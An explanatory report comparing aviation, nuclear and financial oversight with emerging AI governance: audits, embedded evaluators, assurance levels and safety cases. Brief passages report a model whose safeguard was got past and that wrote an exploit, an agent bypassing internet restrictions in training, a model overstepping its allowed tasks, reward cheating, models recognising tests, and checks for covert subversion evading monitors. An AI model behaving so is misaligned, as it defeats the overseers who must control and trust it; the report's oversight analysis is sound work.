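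On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. The crew had never heard of MCAS. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software.

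On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines MAX after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could hardly turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

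An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its own engineers had fully understood it. Delegation gets much of the blame for these crashes, and the manufacturer's employees did have mixed loyalties, but a regulator with limited staff has to delegate some findings and keep others for itself. It can't choose well between them if only the manufacturer knows which parts of the design have become dangerous.

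The MAX began returning to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots train for it in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who makes findings on its behalf, and forbids manufacturers to pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical features. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing managers could still retaliate against these employees. The FAA had meanwhile taken back certifying each MAX that left the factory, and it began returning part of this work to Boeing only in September 2025.

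### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and now usually has two at each site. They can walk into the control room unannounced, read the plant's records and attend its meetings. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so they don't become too friendly with the staff.

Inspectors' constant access did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. In 2001 the NRC wanted operators of similar reactors to check the lids for cracks. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but the agency let the company wait until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. Deposits from the leak had been clogging air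 filters for years. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the delay. The inspectors could have looked into the deposits and the agency could have closed the plant, but they were not willing to use those powers.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

After about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC had focused on equipment and written rules and paid too little attention to how people ran the plants. It also wanted the industry to set higher standards for itself. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December, partly because they feared that another accident at any plant would put them all out of business.

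About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other plants spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

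Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company act. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes one such case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO's peer reviewers had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company acted only after the regulator, the NRC, shut the plant in March 1987 on learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

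Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor each year by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and nobody can separate the two effects. Keeping INPO's reports confidential presumably encourages candour, but it also prevents the public from checking how strict INPO is.

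### Rival proposals for AI

Each of these arrangements now has advocates in AI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. The White House was unenthusiastic, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of that month, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

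In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body for AI. He based the idea on Finra, which polices American brokers under government oversight and is funded by them. AI developers would fund the new body, but independent experts would make up most of its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

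The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's plan. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected that international standards bodies in finance had worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would therefore lack the feature of Finra that Hassabis had relied on to make the tests compulsory. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the body would accredit auditors, but its planners had not agreed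 whether it should test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round.

Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy. In December he backed principles launched by King Charles III. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

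David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued for peer review in the Los Angeles Times. He distinguishes learning about new risks from punishing companies that break rules, two jobs that people often combine under "regulation". INPO does the first, and he thinks an AI consortium could too, because a few companies control most of the market and employ the people who understand the technology. He accepts that the companies will be reluctant to lend key engineers or reveal trade secrets.

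Competition is a larger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear power. When INPO began, most utilities served separate regions and lost no customers by helping a neighbour, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Victor himself also thinks the US government can no longer credibly threaten the industry with harsher rules. INPO had the support of a credible regulator at Peach Bottom, because the regulator had just closed the plant.

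### What exists by December 2026

In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled the signing of the earlier version because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

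On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check this monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, creates no supervising agency or government certificate, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

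The Center for AI Safety writes in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that these four commitments contain little the leading companies had not already promised. It thinks the agreement to meet regularly and set common standards could matter more, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and four of the companies have already been sued on that ground. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety official, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

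After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord would hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps customers see who audits a company, but it does not show whether the audits are good.

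The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers resemble the NRC's authority to shut a plant more than the FDA's authority to keep a drug off the market.

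### Evaluators inside the company

The closest AI equivalent of a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR such access. The update argued that outsiders can examine details too sensitive to publish and then report their conclusions to the public.

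Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

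These terms are better than the ones METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could then remove anything that was not already public. They still fall short of the NRC's, because Anthropic chose its inspectors and can presumably dismiss them, and the inspectors have no regulator to call on if they find something alarming. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

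Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an evaluator less. The American aviation law of 2020 protects Boeing's delegated staff for much the same reason.

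Governments can obstruct inspection too. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block in October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### How much an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of sending a model questions to years of examining a company from the inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how far to rely on it. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

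| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it adds | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Finds obvious dangers and glaring gaps, but mostly takes the company's word | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether staff follow its policies | Early to mid-2026 |
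| 3, high | Years | All models, including their weights; full training data; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | Watches major decisions as they happen and looks for undisclosed training | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to data centres | Rules out serious deception by the company | Perhaps late 2027 |

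At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would not cover abilities that are harder to bring out, or another model the company was using internally. At level 2, she would also check that customers receive the model she tested, a check that a hospital renting a model cannot do for itself. She would also review most or all of the company's safety case, its written argument that the system is safe enough.

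Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a report on one part can mislead. A company may protect its customer-facing service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and then run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would suit AI better than a certificate that stays valid for years.

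They recommend level 1 for advanced models generally and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. On their scale, METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to level 2. It gives evaluators more day-to-day access than that level requires, but they cannot see the model's architecture, so they do not have the authority to examine anything they choose. MCAS is a reason to take this limit seriously, because a company may not realise, or may not admit, that the detail it withholds is the important one.

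### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that more access does not help if the auditor has a reason to go easy on the client. Scholl is objecting to a plan from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, under which the government would set safety goals and license private verifiers. An AI developer could choose which verifier certifies it, and certification would give it some protection from lawsuits.

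Scholl compares the verifiers with the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had certified these agencies too, but any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them, while a strict agency lost business immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government demands, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Customers may not push for more, because much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it, whereas the buyer of a building wants strict fire rules to protect his own property.

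Fathom answers that a verifier could lose its licence if its clients cause harm. That answer is weak if the harm takes years to appear, as it did with the loans. Brundage and colleagues suggest stronger protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. A separate body could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has supervised the auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal.

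Another remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that a company cannot choose a lenient one. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers develop better methods. But there is good evidence that it makes auditors more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

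The experiment supports Scholl's diagnosis, since the auditors whom factories chose and paid did falsify readings. It also suggests that how auditors are paid and assigned matters more than whether they are private. The same fix would be harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can check a reading by measuring the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent teams may honestly reach different conclusions about a model. Random assignment also requires several capable auditors, and at present only a handful of small organisations can do this work. A reader of Scholl's article adds that the rating agencies could at least read every loan, whereas an AI auditor can understand only part of a model.

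### Who can stop a release

Two decisions in 2026 show who could stop an advanced model in practice. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they did this simply by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote a program to exploit them. Within days of the launch, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export controls, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide overnight. TechCentral reports that Anthropic thought the danger was exaggerated, because less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

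Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author had contributed to the administration's own AI strategy, argued that the supposedly voluntary review had become a licensing system whose requirements were unknown even to the officials who ran it. OpenAI meanwhile had to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The concern about cyberattacks was legitimate, as the author accepts. But Anthropic had no standard to meet like the one for drug companies, which know from the statute that they must show their products to be safe and effective, and which receive a written explanation if the FDA refuses approval. Hassabis's plan would have provided a published test, although the government would have kept its export-control powers.

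OpenAI made the second decision itself. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was allowed to do. This reason is clearer than the one Anthropic received. But to use it as a criterion, someone would have to specify the tests and how often a model may overstep, and OpenAI would have to apply the same limit to its next model. Nobody outside the company had a duty to make this decision, and OpenAI could reverse it.

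A developer can stop its own release, the US government can stop it under a law written for physical exports, and the European Commission can act within the EU if it finds a serious risk. These powers all depend on the developer still controlling the model. In 1937, FDA staff could recover Massengill's elixir by following the shipping records, but once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall the copies.

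## Safety cases as written arguments

Anyone with the power to stop a release needs to know why the developer thinks the product is safe. In several industries, the company must give its reasons in a safety case, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The argument starts with a top claim, for example that a reactor can run at full power without unacceptable risk. The top claim is broken into sub-claims that together imply it, and each sub-claim is supported by tests, calculations and records. The company must also explain every step, because a test result supports a claim only if there is a reason to connect the two.

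Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988 and 167 men died. The public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and the owners of high-rise buildings now write safety cases too.

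### Arguments instead of rules

Under a prescriptive rule, a company must take a specific measure, such as fitting fire walls of a certain thickness, and an inspector checks that it has done so. Under a safety-case system, the regulator sets a goal and the company chooses how to meet it. An offshore operator might have to show that the crew could shelter from a fire until they could leave, but it could use walls, water sprays or distance to protect them.

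Safety cases suit new designs, for which nobody has written rules yet. But judging an argument is harder than measuring a wall to check that it meets a rule, because the reviewer has to understand the platform nearly as well as the operator does. The operator also has an incentive to find its own argument convincing.

Most industries mix the two approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of argument: that a company followed the rules, that the system behaves as it should, and that someone has looked for its vulnerabilities. They think very dangerous systems need all three, and find arguments about behaviour the most persuasive.

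### Eight steps to a safety case

The argument comes at the end of a longer process. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight steps, using an aircraft's autopilot as their main example. The last column applies their analysis to a product built on a foundation model.

| Step | For an autopilot | Who can do it for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail | The product's builder |
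| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the aircraft within a set range of its altitude | The product's builder |
| 3. Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | The product's builder, though the model's developer can look for dangers common to most products |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | The product's builder |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | Ask what happens if a sensor fails | The product's builder |
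| 6. Specify how the system will work | Which sensors it compares, and what it does if they disagree | The builder for the product; the developer for the model, but only in part |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Code reviews, automated analysis and tests | Both, but with weak evidence about the model |
| 8. Write the safety case | The argument for letting it carry passengers | The product's builder, using the developer's evidence |

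Engineers usually repeat some of these steps. If they add an extinguisher because the electronics might catch fire, they have to go back and ask what happens if the extinguisher fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important and the most likely to go wrong. They criticise "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal for mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, because it explicitly covers only steps 1, 4 and 7, which leaves the search for hazards implicit at best.

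A model's developer could still work through the first five steps for a few typical products, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and learn which general claims about the model would help the people who build on it.

### A small case for a hospital

Take the hospital whose AI model adds warnings about dangerous combinations of drugs, while its database and its pharmacists' checks stay in place. The hospital's top claim is that adding the model does not make a dangerous combination more likely to reach a patient. It might support this with four sub-claims and the following invented evidence:

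| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model cannot cancel a prescription or a database warning | An inspection of its permissions | Separate software blocks every action not on a short list |
| 2. Doctors heed the database's warnings as often as before | Records from a one-month trial | Doctors who were tired of false alarms would have dismissed more warnings |
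| 3. Pharmacists check as carefully as before | They caught 57 of 60 planted errors during the trial, the same as in the month before | Pharmacists who had grown careless would have missed more |
| 4. The hospital is using the model it tested | A dated version and a contract | The developer has promised not to change that version |

A reviewer would first check whether the four sub-claims together guarantee the top claim, and they don't. Doctors might prescribe less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. Pharmacists would then receive a larger number of dangerous prescriptions and miss the same proportion as before, so more would reach patients. The hospital needs a fifth sub-claim, supported by evidence, that the number of dangerous prescriptions doctors write has not increased.

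The third sub-claim is the weakest, because people may take longer than a month to start relying on a machine that is nearly always right. The pharmacists did catch 57 errors in the test, but that doesn't show how carefully they will check next year. Without sub-claim 3, the other evidence is not enough to support the top claim. Testing the model on more charts wouldn't help, but the hospital could keep planting errors every month and switch the model off if the pharmacists began to miss more of them.

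Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases, to bring out such problems. Writers may use only five kinds of argument step, and in each one the sub-claims should logically guarantee the claim above. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the point it disputes, as a "defeater". The writers must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They must also separate what they measured (57 errors caught) from what they conclude (the pharmacists are still careful).

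To judge how much a piece of evidence $E$ adds to a claim $C$, they can ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose pharmacists who will stay careful would produce the hospital's result 90% of the time, and pharmacists who are growing careless would produce it 80% of the time. Someone who started with 50% confidence in sub-claim 3 should then raise it only to 53%. If the trial had lasted a year, and pharmacists who were growing careless would have done as well only 20% of the time, that confidence should rise to 82%. For the same reason, good behaviour in a safety test adds little evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test.

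### Whether a confidence figure means anything

The hospital could then calculate its confidence in the top claim. If it is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, so it can be at least 75% confident that all five are true. If its confidence in sub-claim 3 drops to 53%, that minimum falls to 33%.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the existing ways of working out such probabilities "fairly weak". They think the figures are mainly useful for matching the effort spent on a case to the risk. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA were more critical in a 2017 review of the proposed methods. They found that advocates usually offered an example with a plausible answer, rather than experiments or historical evidence, and that the methods could also give implausible answers. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to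 an argument that an AI model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument.

The critics have the stronger argument about AI. A figure of 95% has to be based on the record of many similar systems, as it can be for aircraft software, but AI models have hardly any such record. The calculation also includes only the doubts that somebody wrote down. Before the reviewer thought of careless doctors, the four sub-claims in the hospital's safety case would have given it a minimum of 80%.

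Some arguments need no such figure. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. The hospital's first sub-claim is similar because it depends on what the software allows rather than on how the model behaves.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

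On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, probably during the refuelling, and reached a duct carrying very hot air.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Its writers assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

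He found faults at every stage. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and roughly another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk from the hot duct as "tolerable" without an adequate basis. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed BAE's work without reading its reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", whose name would encourage writers to look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered the idea and rejected it. A new name might have helped a little, but it would not have ensured that people read the reports.

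### The first safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. It left out the firms that build products on those models, although only those firms can do most of the first five steps.

Researchers at the British institute, Apollo Research and elsewhere then published templates and sketches of such cases. One shows how a developer might argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Another argues that a developer's controls would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once its models reached a certain level of ability. The company would identify the most immediate risks from models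 that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, think this research uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Engineers reduce an aircraft engine's dangers throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of their argument that it is safe. The AI documents mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. In the cyberattack template, for example, test results support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of attack, with no argument in between. Some of the documents also consider only catastrophes, which one defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that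 level.

They add that supporters justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI developers adopt the name without the methods. This is persuasive, but their own example is not a complete case either. Its top claim is that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe, but it covers only two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They present these as two of many hazards, so the example shows how to lay out an argument but does not establish that any model is safe.

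Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would rather developers publish risk reports than safety cases, because he thinks writing a case for safety worsens people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case is a reason to take Greenblatt's concern seriously, since it failed even though BAE Systems and the ministry knew the method far better than any AI company does.

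### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on an advanced model. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Days earlier, the company had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

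The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it during training, and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. If the staff on duty did not respond to a serious alert in time, the training run would pause automatically.

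Several of the other measures would help keep the safety case from becoming a paper exercise. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the team that wrote the case would write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, which the training team would have to answer. Research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, invalidated the case. Nobody wrote a dissenting report on the Nimrod. Such a report might have drawn attention to the open hazards if the people who approved the case had read it.

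This partly answers the criticism from York, because developers would have to make the argument while they could still change the model. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

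In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of ability, but did not say how anyone would enforce this.

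Outside assessors are now examining part of OpenAI's argument. As thezvi describes the arrangement, a team from Apollo Research will spend four months on four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

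The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, assessors who found no attempts couldn't tell whether there were none or they had missed them. OpenAI would then have to rely mostly on the first claim, which concerns what training rewarded rather than what the model learned from it.
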